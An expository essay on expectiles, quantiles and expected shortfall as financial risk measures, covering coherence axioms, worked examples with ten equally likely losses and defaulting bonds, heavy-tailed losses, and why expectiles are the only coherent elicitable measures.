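# Expectiles versus quantiles as risk measures

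## Quantiles, expectiles and what is asked of a risk measure

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain loss into a single number. Banks, insurers and their supervisors usually read this number as the capital a firm must hold today as a buffer against losses it may suffer later. A trading desk does not know what it will lose over the next ten days. At best it has a probability distribution, which gives the possible losses and how likely each one is. A single figure cannot capture everything in a distribution, so people disagree about which features the capital requirement should reflect.

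For decades the usual risk measure in finance was the variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, which became dominant after Harry Markowitz published his portfolio theory in 1952. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015) describe two drawbacks of variance in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*. It counts an unexpected gain as heavily as an unexpected loss, and it is infinite for some loss distributions. Over roughly the two decades before their paper, value at risk replaced variance in many applications. The main rivals to value at risk are expected shortfall and the expectile, and comparing the three requires exact definitions.

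Write L for the loss. Positive values are losses and negative values are gains, so the dangerous outcomes sit at the upper end of the distribution and the dangerous levels are those close to 1. (Some of the literature counts profits as positive, including Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*; there the dangerous levels are close to 0.)

The quantile at level α is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. A high quantile used as a risk measure is called value at risk, or VaR. If a portfolio has a one-day VaR of 10 million at level 0.99, the chance of losing more than 10 million in a day is at most 1%. VaR does not measure how far the loss might exceed 10 million.

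Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average loss in the worst (1 − α) share of cases. At level 0.99 it averages over the worst one per cent. Formally it is the average of all the quantiles from level α upwards:

ES at level α = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of the quantile at level u, for u from α to 1.

The glossary of the Basel standards for banks, published by the Bank for International Settlements, defines expected shortfall more loosely as the average of all potential losses that exceed the VaR. The two definitions agree for a continuous distribution. They can differ when single outcomes have positive probability, though they happen to agree in the ten-loss example below.

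The expectile at level τ is the value e at which τ times the expected excess of the loss above e equals (1 − τ) times its expected distance below e. This definition is easier to understand alongside the quantile, because both are solutions to the same kind of forecasting problem.

### Two lopsided penalties

Suppose a forecaster must name a number x before the loss is known, and is then penalized according to how far x is from the loss. The forecast that minimizes the expected penalty is the median if the penalty is the absolute error, and the mean if it is the squared error. Both penalties treat overestimates and underestimates alike. That seems wrong for capital, since holding too little is worse than holding too much, so the penalty should be heavier when the loss exceeds the forecast.

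Take the absolute error first. The forecaster pays α(L − x) when the loss exceeds x and (1 − α)(x − L) when it does not. With α = 0.9, each unit of underestimation costs nine times as much as a unit of overestimation. Now raise the forecast by a tiny amount h. Every outcome above x becomes cheaper by αh, and every outcome at or below x becomes dearer by (1 − α)h. The expected penalty therefore changes by

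h × [(1 − α) P(L ≤ x) − α P(L > x)] = h × [P(L ≤ x) − α].

While P(L ≤ x) is smaller than α, this change is negative, so raising the forecast helps. It stops helping once P(L ≤ x) reaches α, and the x at which this happens is by definition the α-quantile. The calculation depends only on probabilities, not on the sizes of the errors. *Regression Quantiles* (Koenker and Bassett, 1978) started from this minimisation problem and extended it to linear models, which let statisticians estimate how a quantile varies with explanatory variables.

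Nine years later, Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, used squares in place of absolute values. The penalty becomes τ(L − x)² when the loss exceeds x and (1 − τ)(x − L)² when it does not. Write (L − x)⁺ for the excess of the loss above x, counted as zero if there is none, and (x − L)⁺ for the distance below x, and let E stand for the expected value. Differentiating the expected penalty with respect to x gives

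−2τ E[(L − x)⁺] + 2(1 − τ) E[(x − L)⁺],

and setting this to zero gives the first-order condition of the expectile:

τ E[(L − e)⁺] = (1 − τ) E[(e − L)⁺].

As e rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so they are equal at exactly one value of e. At τ = 1/2 the weights cancel, so the expected excess above e equals the expected distance below it. The first minus the second is always E[L] − e, so e is the mean. Expectiles therefore generalize the mean in the same way that quantiles generalize the median.

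Powell and Newey wanted to test whether the errors in a regression have constant spread and a symmetric distribution, not to set capital requirements. They recommended their estimators partly because these are much simpler to calculate than regression quantiles. Abdous and Remillard trace the name "regression expectiles" to Powell and Newey's paper. Ziegel cites Kuan and colleagues (2009) for the use of expectiles as a risk measure.

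Side by side, the two constructions look like this:

| | Quantile q at level α | Expectile e at level τ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | asymmetric absolute error | asymmetric squared error |
| Balance condition | (1 − α) P(L ≤ q) = α P(L > q) | (1 − τ) E[(e − L)⁺] = τ E[(L − e)⁺] |
| In words | a share α of the probability lies at or below q | a share τ of the expected distance from e lies below e |
| At level 1/2 | median | mean |
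| Exists when | always | the mean is finite |

The quantile's balance condition holds exactly for continuous distributions. If a single value of L has positive probability, P(L ≤ q) may jump past α without ever equalling it. *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) draws the comparison in the third row, that an expectile has much the same interpretation as a quantile, with distance in place of the number of observations.

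Read as capital, the expectile condition concerns money left over and money missing. If a firm holds e and the loss is smaller, some of the capital is left; if the loss is larger, the firm is short. At the expectile the expected surplus is τ/(1 − τ) times the expected shortage, so nine times at level 0.9 and ninety-nine times at level 0.99. A little algebra puts the same condition into another useful form, which Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve, in *An expectile computation cookbook*, use as the basis for their algorithms:

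e = E[L] + (2τ − 1)/(1 − τ) × E[(L − e)⁺].

The expectile e is the mean loss plus a multiple of the expected shortage. The expected shortage itself depends on e, so for most standard distributions e has to be found numerically.

The last row of the table matters for losses with heavy tails. The tail index ξ measures how heavy a tail is. For a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, the probability of a loss above x falls off like x to the power −1/ξ, so a larger ξ makes huge losses more likely. The mean is finite only if ξ is below 1, and the variance only if ξ is below 1/2. In *Risk measures beyond quantiles*, Daouia and Stupfler (2025) estimated ξ at about 0.71 for a set of 166 storm losses in China and about 0.57 for tornado losses in the United States. Such losses have a finite mean but infinite variance, so the expected squared penalty is infinite whatever the forecast.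 The expectile still exists, because its balance condition involves only expected distances. Daouia and Stupfler also make the minimisation work by subtracting from the penalty the amount a forecast of zero would have incurred, which keeps the expectation finite without changing the best forecast. Once ξ reaches 1, neither the expectile nor ES exists, while VaR still does.

### Ten equally likely losses

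For example, suppose the loss is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the level is 0.9.

Finding the quantile only requires counting. Nine of the ten losses are at or below 9, so P(L ≤ 9) = 0.9. No smaller value reaches this probability, so VaR is 9.

For the expectile, it helps to guess first which two losses it falls between. Try 7 and 8. The losses above e are then 8, 9 and 10, which sum to 27, so their total excess is 27 − 3e. The losses below are 1 to 7, which sum to 28, so the total distance below is 7e − 28. Each total should carry a factor of one tenth for the probability, but the factor is the same on both sides and cancels. The balance condition becomes

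0.9 × (27 − 3e) = 0.1 × (7e − 28)

24.3 − 2.7e = 0.7e − 2.8

27.1 = 3.4e

e ≈ 7.97.

The answer lies between 7 and 8, as assumed, and there is only one solution, so no other range needs checking. A wrong assumption would give a value outside the assumed range. For example, assuming that e lies between 8 and 9 gives 20.7 = 2.6e, or e ≈ 7.96, which is below 8.

At 7.97 the expected excess above is about 0.309 and the expected distance below is about 2.779, nine times as much. The mean-plus-loading formula gives the same result, with a mean of 5.5 and a multiplier of 8 at level 0.9, since 5.5 + 8 × 0.309 is about 7.97. The expectile is also a weighted average in which each loss above it counts nine times and each loss below it once, which gives (9 × 27 + 28)/(9 × 3 + 7) = 271/34, or about 7.97.

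ES at level 0.9 is the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. Here that tenth consists of the single loss 10, so ES is 10. Averaging all losses at or above the VaR would instead give 9.5, the mean of 9 and 10, because those two outcomes have a combined probability of a fifth rather than a tenth. Emmer and colleagues give the term that corrects for this difference.

So the same distribution and level yield 7.97, 9 and 10. Expectile and quantile levels are on different scales, so these figures don't show that expectiles are lenient. A regulator who wanted more capital could choose a higher τ. In this example, an expectile of 9 requires a level of about 0.973, because at 9 the expected distance below is 3.6 and the expected excess is 0.1, and 3.6/3.7 is about 0.973.

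The two penalties can now be checked against their targets. The table gives the expected penalty at level 0.9 for four possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected asymmetric squared error | Expected asymmetric absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (mean) | 4.13 | 1.25 |
| 7.97 (expectile) | 1.85 | 0.56 |
| 9 (VaR) | 2.13 | 0.45 |
| 10 (ES) | 2.85 | 0.45 |

The squared penalty is lowest at the expectile, where it is 1.85, compared with 2.13 at the VaR. The absolute penalty is lowest at the VaR, at 0.45, and rises to 0.56 at the expectile. Because a different forecast minimises each penalty, these figures do not show that either forecast is better in general.

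The tie between 9 and 10 in the last column is exact. Every forecast from 9 to 10 has an expected absolute penalty of 0.45, because moving up within that gap adds as much penalty on the nine lower losses as it removes on the top one. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) counts any number in such an interval as a quantile, while VaR is defined as the smallest. Expectiles are always unique, so this ambiguity arises only for quantiles, and only when the distribution has a gap at the chosen level.

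### Four requirements for a capital rule

In the 1990s, people chose risk measures largely out of habit and convenience. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed starting instead with the properties that a sensible rule ought to have. They took the capital interpretation literally and defined the risk of an unacceptable position as the smallest extra amount that, placed in a prudent investment, would make the position acceptable. They called a measure coherent if it had four properties. In what follows, ρ(L) denotes the capital that the rule assigns to the loss L.

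A coherent measure is monotone. If one position never loses more than another, it must not need more capital, so L₁ ≤ L₂ implies ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). Without this property, a firm could cut its capital requirement by taking on a position that is worse in every outcome.

It is translation invariant, so ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a for any fixed amount a. A sure extra loss of one million raises the requirement by one million, and a million in cash set against the position lowers it by the same amount. Without this property, people could not read the output as an amount of money. The variance lacks it, since adding a sure loss leaves the variance unchanged.

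The risk measure is positively homogeneous, meaning that ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for every h ≥ 0. Doubling a position doubles the capital it needs, and switching from euros to cents only multiplies the figure by one hundred. This is probably the easiest of the four requirements to doubt, because a very large holding may be more than twice as hard to sell in a crisis as one half its size. Some later authors replaced it with a weaker requirement for that reason.

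Finally, it is subadditive, which means the risk of two positions held together is never more than the sum of their separate risks: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). Diversification usually helps, so a risk measure should not penalize it. A head office that gives each desk its own limit also needs those limits to add up to a safe bound for the whole firm. If the property fails, a bank may be able to shrink its total requirement by splitting itself into separate companies, without changing what it owns. Most of the argument about coherence concerns this property, because VaR can violate it.

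Two other terms are useful alongside the axioms. A risk measure is law-invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the loss, so two positions with the same distribution get the same capital. VaR, ES and expectiles are all law-invariant, and without this property nobody could estimate a risk measure from past losses alone. Two losses are comonotonic if they are both increasing functions of one underlying factor, so that they always rise and fall together. Neither can hedge the other, so one can reasonably require the capital for the combined position to equal the sum of the separate amounts, with no discount for diversification. Emmer and colleagues treat this requirement as a natural companion to subadditivity, but expectiles do not satisfy it.

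### Forecasts that someone can score

The axioms describe how a rule should behave if the distribution of losses is known. In practice a bank has to estimate that distribution, so its risk figure for tomorrow is a forecast. A supervisor will want to backtest such forecasts, that is, to check them against the losses that occurred. But unlike the temperature, the true VaR or expectile for a given day can't be observed even afterwards, when the loss is known. All anyone can do is compute a penalty, called a scoring function, from each forecast and outcome, average the penalties over many days, and see which forecaster did best.

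The choice of scoring function can change which forecaster ranks best, as a simulation in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows. Gneiting generated 100,000 daily values of a very volatile asset and had three imaginary forecasters predict each one a day ahead. The statistician knew the process that produced the data and always reported the true conditional mean, the optimist always said 5, and the pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error of the three, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist won when Gneiting measured error relative to the forecast. The rankings differ because, of these scores, only squared error is minimized on average by forecasting the mean. Under absolute error the best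 forecast is the median, which for this process is less than half the mean, and a forecaster who reported it scored 0.86.

The remedy is to match the score to the quantity. A scoring function is consistent for a risk measure if, whatever the distribution, reporting the measure's true value gives the lowest possible expected score. It is strictly consistent if every other report gives a higher expected score. When a quantile has several admissible values, as between 9 and 10 above, this condition applies only to reports outside the interval. A risk measure is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent scoring function. Gneiting traces the idea to work by Kent Osband in 1985, much of it never published, and the term to a 2008 paper by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham. His own paper applied the idea to forecasts in many fields, including finance.

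Quantiles and expectiles are elicitable almost by construction, since each is the solution to a minimisation problem whose penalty serves as the score. The table of penalties for the ten losses illustrates this in a single case. The same paper proved that no such scoring function exists for ES, provided the class of possible distributions is reasonably broad. That result unsettled people in finance, because many of them had adopted ES to fix the faults of VaR.

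Expectiles attracted attention because they can be both coherent and elicitable. Ziegel and, independently, Bellini and colleagues showed that expectiles at levels of 1/2 and above are the only law-invariant risk measures with both properties. Advocates of expectiles add that an expectile depends on how large the losses are, whereas a quantile depends only on how often they exceed a threshold.

The case for quantiles is that a risk manager can explain VaR to a board in one sentence, that VaR exists however heavy the tail, and that it is elicitable too. Its defenders have to argue that failures of subadditivity are rare or tolerable in practice.

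Supporters of ES doubt that elicitability should matter so much. Emmer and colleagues compared the properties of the variance, VaR, ES and expectiles. They conceded that ES is harder to estimate and backtest, but found too little evidence to justify a general switch to expectiles. Bank regulation also favours ES. The market-risk standard published by the Bank for International Settlements requires banks that use their own models to set their capital to compute ES daily at the 97.5th percentile.

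## Why expectiles are coherent and quantiles are not

VaR is monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous, but it is not always subadditive. For example, suppose two bonds default independently, and each loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise.

At level 0.95 the VaR of one bond is 0, because the chance of losing nothing is 96%. With one of each bond, the chance that neither defaults is 0.96², or 92.16%, which is below 95%, and the chance of at most one default is 99.84%. So the pair has a VaR of 100, although the VaRs of the two bonds add up to 0.

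For the 0.95-expectile of one bond, the balance condition is

0.95 × 0.04 × (100 − e) = 0.05 × 0.96 × e,

which gives e ≈ 44.2. For the pair, assume that e lies below 100. The losses above e are then 100, with probability 0.0768, and 200, with probability 0.0016, and the condition becomes

0.95 × [0.0768 × (100 − e) + 0.0016 × (200 − e)] = 0.05 × 0.9216 × e.

Its solution is e ≈ 63.0, well below twice 44.2.

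| Measure at level 0.95 | One bond | Sum of the two separate figures | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expectile | 44.2 | 88.4 | 63.0 |
| ES | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

The problem gets worse with more bonds. A fund that holds 100 units of a single bond loses 10,000 with probability 4%, and its VaR is 0. A fund that holds one unit each of 100 independent bonds has a VaR of 700, because the chance of at most seven defaults is about 95.2%. A manager told to keep VaR low would do best to put everything into one issuer. The 0.95-expectile is about 4,419 for the concentrated fund and 644 for the diversified one.

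The pair's VaR exceeds the sum of the two bonds' VaRs only at levels above 0.9216 and up to 0.96. At 0.97, each bond has a VaR of 100 and so does the pair, which is half the sum of their separate VaRs.

### Why pooling lowers an expectile

Expectiles at levels of 1/2 and above never fail in this way. To prove this, let g(u) = max(τu, (1 − τ)u). When τ is at least 1/2, g multiplies a positive u by τ and a negative u by 1 − τ, so the balance condition of the expectile is E[g(L − e)] = 0.

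The function g is subadditive. Whichever of τ(u + v) and (1 − τ)(u + v) is larger, it splits into a term in u that is at most g(u) and a term in v that is at most g(v). Now let e₁ and e₂ be the expectiles of L₁ and L₂. Putting L₁ − e₁ for u and L₂ − e₂ for v, and taking expectations, gives

E[g(L₁ + L₂ − e₁ − e₂)] ≤ E[g(L₁ − e₁)] + E[g(L₂ − e₂)] = 0.

The expression E[g(L₁ + L₂ − x)] falls as x rises, and it equals zero when x is the expectile of the combined loss. At x = e₁ + e₂ it is zero or negative, so the expectile of the combined loss is no larger than e₁ + e₂. *Generalized quantiles as risk measures* (Bellini, Klar and colleagues, 2014) gives a proof along these lines. The proof requires only finite means, so the two losses may depend on each other in any way.

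The economic reason is that pooling lets spare capital on one position cover a shortage on the other. If a bank holds the two bonds separately with 44.2 against each, the expected shortages total 4.47 and the expected surpluses total 84.84, the nineteen-to-one ratio required at level 0.95. If the bank pools the bonds and keeps all 88.4, then when only one bond defaults, the capital set aside for the other pays part of the loss. This reduces the expected shortage and the expected surplus by 3.39 each, to 1.07 and 81.44. The expected surplus is now 76 times the expected shortage, so the bank can release some capital.

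For continuous distributions, a quantile satisfies a balance condition of the same form, but with a step function in place of g. The step function equals α when there is a shortage of any size and −(1 − α) when there is none. It is not subadditive, because it counts shortages without letting a surplus offset them. If α = 0.95 and there is no capital, one default and one survival contribute 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 when the bonds are held separately, but 0.95 when they are held together.

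The other three axioms follow from the same equation. Adding a sure amount to both the loss and the capital leaves L − e unchanged, which gives translation invariance. Multiplying both by a positive h multiplies g by h, so its expectation stays at zero, which gives positive homogeneity. If a loss gets larger in some outcomes and smaller in none, E[g(L − e)] rises above zero at the old capital, and the capital must increase to bring it back to zero, which gives monotonicity. Bellini and colleagues point out that this monotonicity is strict, meaning that any increase in the loss that has positive probability raises the expectile. VaR and ES are not strictly monotone, because a larger loss well below the tail leaves both unchanged.

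Below level 1/2, the heavier multiplier falls on the surplus, so the minimum of τu and (1 − τ)u replaces the maximum. The minimum is superadditive, so every inequality in the proof reverses, and the expectile of a combined position is at least the sum of the separate expectiles. At level 0.05, for example, each bond has an expectile of 0.219 and the pair has one of 0.455, slightly more than the sum of 0.438. At exactly 1/2, the expectile is the mean, which is additive. The expectile of L at level τ is minus the expectile of −L at level 1 − τ. Because of this symmetry, Delbaen (2013), who counts gains as positive in *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*, works with levels of 1/2 and below.

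### The worst reweighting of the outcomes

Under a mild continuity condition, every coherent risk measure equals the largest expected loss over some set of alternative probabilities. One can think of these alternatives as scenarios a cautious supervisor refuses to rule out. For an expectile at level 1/2 or above the set is easy to describe:

e = the maximum of E[φL] over all positive weights φ with E[φ] = 1 and (largest weight)/(smallest weight) ≤ τ/(1 − τ).

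The weight φ is the factor by which a scenario multiplies the original probability of an outcome. Bellini and colleagues derived this dual form and showed that the maximum is attained by weights proportional to τ for losses above the expectile and to 1 − τ for the rest. Delbaen showed that at every extreme point of the set, meaning a scenario that is not an average of others, the weights also take only two values, with a ratio of exactly τ/(1 − τ).

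At level 0.95 the ratio is 19. For a single bond, the worst scenario multiplies the weight of default relative to survival by 19, which raises the probability of default from 4% to 44.2%. The expected loss is then 44.2, the expectile found above. For the pair, the worst scenario puts the extra weight on every outcome with at least one default. Each bond then defaults with probability 31.5%, and the expected loss is 63.0. This also explains subadditivity, because the same scenario must apply to both bonds and cannot be as bad for each as the scenario chosen for that bond alone.

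ES also has a dual form, in which the weights may lie between 0 and 1/(1 − α). Its worst scenario gives no weight to outcomes outside the tail, whereas an expectile gives every outcome some weight. Bellini and colleagues used this connection to write the expectile as a weighted average of the mean and ES, choosing the proportions and the level of ES that make the result as large as possible. For the ten equally likely losses of the previous section, the mean is 5.5 and the ES at level 0.7 is 9, the average of 8, 9 and 10. The 0.9-expectile is 5/17 of the mean plus 12/17 of that ES, which gives 7.97 as before.

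### Other asymmetric penalties

Squared errors are not the only alternative to absolute ones. An M-quantile is the forecast x that minimises

α E[Φ₁((L − x)⁺)] + (1 − α) E[Φ₂((x − L)⁺)],

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are increasing convex functions. Quantiles and expectiles both belong to this family, and one might hope to find other coherent measures in it. There are none. Bellini and colleagues proved that, among M-quantiles with smooth and strictly convex penalties, only the expectiles at levels of 1/2 and above are coherent.

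The argument combines two requirements. Under positive homogeneity, Φ₁ and Φ₂ must be the same power of the error, since otherwise switching from euros to cents would change the balance between shortage and surplus. Subadditivity then requires the marginal penalty, the derivative of that power, to be convex for shortages and concave for surpluses. For a power b, the derivative is proportional to the error raised to b − 1, which is convex only if b is at least 2 and concave only if b is at most 2, so b must be 2. The level must be at least 1/2 because, where the two sides meet, the slope of the marginal penalty must be at least as steep for shortages as for surpluses. The theorem does not cover quantiles, because the absolute error is not strictly convex, but the example of the two bonds already shows that they are not coherent. Nor does the theorem cover ES, which is coherent but is not an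 M-quantile.

### When VaR is subadditive

Defenders of VaR accept examples like the two bonds but dispute their importance. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that VaR is subadditive for most practical applications, and that coherence alone is therefore no reason to adopt a more complicated measure.

The oldest support for this view comes from elliptical distributions, which include the multivariate normal and Student t distributions. If losses are jointly elliptical, every portfolio's loss has the form m + sZ, where Z has the same symmetric distribution for all portfolios and only the centre m and the scale s differ. VaR is then m plus s times the quantile of Z, which is positive or zero at levels above 1/2. Scales behave like standard deviations, so the scale of a combined position is at most the sum of the separate scales, and at these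 levels the same inequality holds for VaR. Emmer and colleagues take this result from Paul Embrechts and co-authors. Expectiles and ES also reduce to m plus a constant times s in this setting, so a supervisor could make all three measures agree on every portfolio by adjusting their levels, and the choice between them would matter very little.

Many losses are too lopsided for that, and here the defence rests on the tail index ξ. Take two independent losses with the same Pareto tail. Far out in the tail, their sum is large almost always because one of them is large, so the chance that the sum exceeds x is about twice the chance that a single loss does. Since the tail probability falls like x to the power −1/ξ, doubling it multiplies the quantile by 2 to the power ξ. The sum of the separate VaRs is twice one VaR, so

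VaR of the sum / sum of the VaRs ≈ 2^(ξ − 1) at levels close to 1.

The ratio is below 1 exactly when ξ is below 1, which for a Pareto loss is also the condition for a finite mean. At a ξ of 1/3, roughly the value for shares, the VaR of the pair is about 63% of the sum of the two individual VaRs. Embrechts and co-authors proved the general version for independent and identically distributed losses, and another for losses whose dependence follows an Archimedean survival copula. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) shows that VaR is subadditive at every level sufficiently close to 1 under any dependence, as long as the losses have jointly Pareto-like tails with ξ below 1 and do not line up perfectly in the extremes.

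How close the level must be to 1 for VaR to be subadditive depends on the distribution. For two independent Pareto losses with ξ of about 0.91, the chance that their sum exceeds twice the individual VaR is about 5.2% at level 0.95. This is more than 5%, so VaR is superadditive. At level 0.99 the chance is about 0.97%, which is just under 1%, so VaR is subadditive by a small margin.

The evidence from shares favours the defenders of quantiles. Daníelsson and colleagues examined 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks, using 5,000 daily returns for each stock. They found no violations of subadditivity at level 0.99, 12 at level 0.995 and 410 at level 0.999. Even 410 is less than 1% of the pairs, and that count depends on the five worst days of each series.

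Some of those violations probably come from estimation. Banks often estimate VaR by historical simulation, which reads the quantile directly off past losses, and extreme quantiles estimated from a short record are erratic. In simulations with 1,000 days of data from Student t distributions with three degrees of freedom and a dependence parameter of 0.5, Daníelsson and colleagues found violations at level 0.99 in 1.8% of samples, although the theory predicts none deep in the tail. Fitting a smooth Pareto tail removed many of them. With two degrees of freedom, it cut the number of violations in 100,000 samples from 926 to 4 for independent returns, and from 8,398 to 1,125 for dependent ones. Expectiles estimated from a common record are always subadditive without such smoothing, because the proof above applies to any joint distribution, including the one that gives each past day equal probability.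 However, subadditivity conflicts with robustness to outliers.

The defence cannot hold at all levels at once. Mohammed (2025) proved in *VaR at Its Extremes* that for losses that are never negative, VaR can be subadditive at every level only if the losses are comonotonic, in which case it is exactly additive. So if a portfolio's VaR is below the sum of the individual VaRs at one level, it must be above the sum at another. For the bonds, it is above the sum at 0.95 and below it at 0.97. VaR's defenders consider this harmless as long as subadditivity fails only at levels nobody uses.

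### Credit, catastrophe and operational losses

For credit portfolios, VaR can penalize diversification at the levels regulators use. A bond or loan has a small chance of a large but limited loss, so its tail is not Pareto-like and the theorems above do not apply. In an example from Daníelsson and colleagues, each of two assets has a standard normal loss plus, with probability 0.9%, an independent shock of 10. Each asset has a VaR of 3.1 at level 0.99, because the probability of a shock is just under 1%. The pair suffers at least one shock with probability 1.8%, so its VaR is 9.8, more than the 6.2 that the separate VaRs add up to. Daníelsson and colleagues consider the example especially relevant to credit risk.

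The danger is greatest for concentrated positions whose default probability is just below the tail probability, and selecting assets to keep VaR low tends to produce such positions. The danger shrinks when each book is well diversified. Two separate books of 100 independent bonds each, with the 4% default probability used above, have VaRs of 700 apiece at level 0.95. The merged book has a VaR of 1,300, which is less than their sum of 1,400. The objection is therefore stronger against using VaR to set limits for individual desks or to choose a portfolio than against using it to summarize the risk of a large loan book.

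Catastrophe and operational losses raise a different difficulty, because their tails may be so heavy that the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected published estimates of the tail parameter, which is 1/ξ. Converted to ξ, some of them are:

| Kind of loss | Estimated ξ |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.67 to 1.67 |
| Wildfire suppression in Alberta | about 1.18 |
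| Nuclear power accidents | 1.43 to 1.67 |
| Operational losses in eight lines of banking business | 0.83 to 1.43 |
| Cyber losses | 1.43 to 1.67 |

Six of the eight operational estimates of ξ are above 1, though only two significantly so. When ξ is above 1, the ratio in the earlier formula exceeds 1, and VaR penalises diversification deep in the tail. In *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*, Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) showed that for independent Pareto losses with ξ above 1, VaR is superadditive at every level, even if the losses have different tail indices. They also showed that VaR cannot be superadditive at every level when all the means are finite, unless the losses are comonotonic.

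Whether this is a fault in VaR is debatable. If an insurer splits a fixed exposure among several independent losses of this kind, its chance of exceeding any given threshold goes up or stays the same. Chen and Wang conclude that anyone who prefers smaller losses should avoid diversifying, whatever their attitude to risk. On that reading, VaR is right and the subadditivity axiom is wrong for such losses. *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) objects that the conclusion depends on changing the meaning of "riskier" from "more spread out around the mean" to "larger". The objection is fair about terminology, but capital exists to absorb large losses, so the size of a loss seems more relevant here than its spread around the mean.

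Expectiles and ES do not solve this problem, since both need a finite mean. Capping the loss makes the mean finite, and a cap is reasonable because no insurer can lose more than it has promised to pay. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that there can still be a penalty for diversifying if the cap is high enough. With a cap, the expectile exists and is subadditive, but its value depends heavily on the cap. For a Pareto loss of at least 1 with ξ = 1.25, the 0.99-expectile is about 5,100 with a cap of a million and about 27,400 with a cap of a billion, while the VaR at level 0.99 is 316 in both cases. That sensitivity may be appropriate where a contract fixes the cap. For operational losses there is usually no contract, so a bank would have to justify most of its capital figure by a cap that it cannot determine from its loss records.

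## Why expectiles are the only coherent measures that can be elicited

Many risk measures are coherent, including ES, the mean, and any weighted average of the two. Requiring elicitability as well rules out nearly all of them, because of a simple fact about mixtures that goes back to Osband's 1985 work.

Mixing two distributions F and G means drawing the loss from F with probability p and from G with probability 1 − p. This differs from holding two positions together in a portfolio, which gives the loss L₁ + L₂. By Osband's condition, an elicitable measure that has the same value t for F and for G also has the value t for every mixture of them.

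To prove it, let s be the scoring function and λ the probability of heads. Under the mixture, the expected penalty of a forecast x is

λ × (expected penalty of x under F) + (1 − λ) × (expected penalty of x under G).

Any forecast other than t makes both terms larger, so t is the only minimiser of their sum. The value of the measure is the forecast that minimises the expected penalty, so its value for the mixture is t.

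Statisticians say such a measure has convex level sets. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) notes that decision theorists call this property betweenness.

### How ES fails the condition

At level 0.5, ES is the average loss over the worse half of cases. A guaranteed loss of 1 has an ES of 1. A loss that is 2 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise also has an ES of 1, because its worse half is split equally between losses of 2 and 0.

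Now let a fair coin decide between them. The loss is then 2 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8. The worse half contains all of the 2s and a probability of 3/8 from the 1s, so

ES = (2 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8) / (1/2) = 1.25.

Suppose a score for ES existed. A forecast of 1 would have to do better on average than a forecast of 1.25 on losses from either distribution alone. It would therefore also do better on losses drawn half from each, even though their correct ES is 1.25.

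The whole distribution determines which outcomes count as the worst. The worse half of the second loss includes some zeros. In the mixture, 1s from the other distribution replace those zeros, so the average rises.

Gneiting used a construction of this kind to show that ES is not elicitable at any level. At level 0.975, for instance, suppose one loss is 0 with probability 97.5% and 1 or 5 with probability 1.25% each. Another is 2 with probability 97.5% and 3 with probability 2.5%. Both have an ES of 3, but their equal mixture has an ES of 3.25. Continuous distributions concentrated near these points give similar examples. The variance is not elicitable either, as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows for distributions with different means. A loss that is always 0 and one that is always 10 both have a variance of zero, but a fair coin toss between them has a variance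 of 25.

Ziegel notes that the failure of ES was in the literature before anyone connected it with forecasting. It appears as an example in Weber's *Distribution-Invariant Risk Measures, Information, and Dynamic Consistency* (2003, published in a journal in 2006), which is about how capital requirements should change as information arrives. In the first example, a bank that will learn the result of the coin toss tomorrow knows that its ES will then be 1 either way, yet its ES today is 1.25. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, consider it plausible that a random choice between two positions with equal capital requirements should need that same capital. But one can also defend the 1.25, because the worse half of the possible outcomes has a higher average loss before the toss than after it.

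### Why expectiles pass

The expectile e solves E[g(L − e)] = 0, where g multiplies shortages by τ and surpluses by 1 − τ. An expected value under a mixture of F and G is a weighted average of the expected values under F and G. If F and G have the same expectile e, then E[g(L − e)] is zero under both, so it is zero under the mixture, and e is the mixture's expectile too.

The two losses from the ES counterexample illustrate this at level 0.75, where both have an expectile of 1. For the risky loss, the expected distance below 1 is 3/4 and the expected excess above 1 is 1/4, which gives the three-to-one ratio that this level requires. In the equal mixture of the two losses, these values are 3/8 and 1/8. The ratio is unchanged, so the expectile is still 1.

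Gneiting calls a function of forecast and outcome an identification function if its expected value is zero exactly when the forecast is right. For the mean, this function is the forecast minus the outcome. For the α-quantile of a continuous distribution, it is 1 − α if the loss is at or below the forecast and −α if the loss is above it. Any measure with an identification function satisfies Osband's condition, by the argument just given for expectiles, so ES, which fails the condition, has no identification function.

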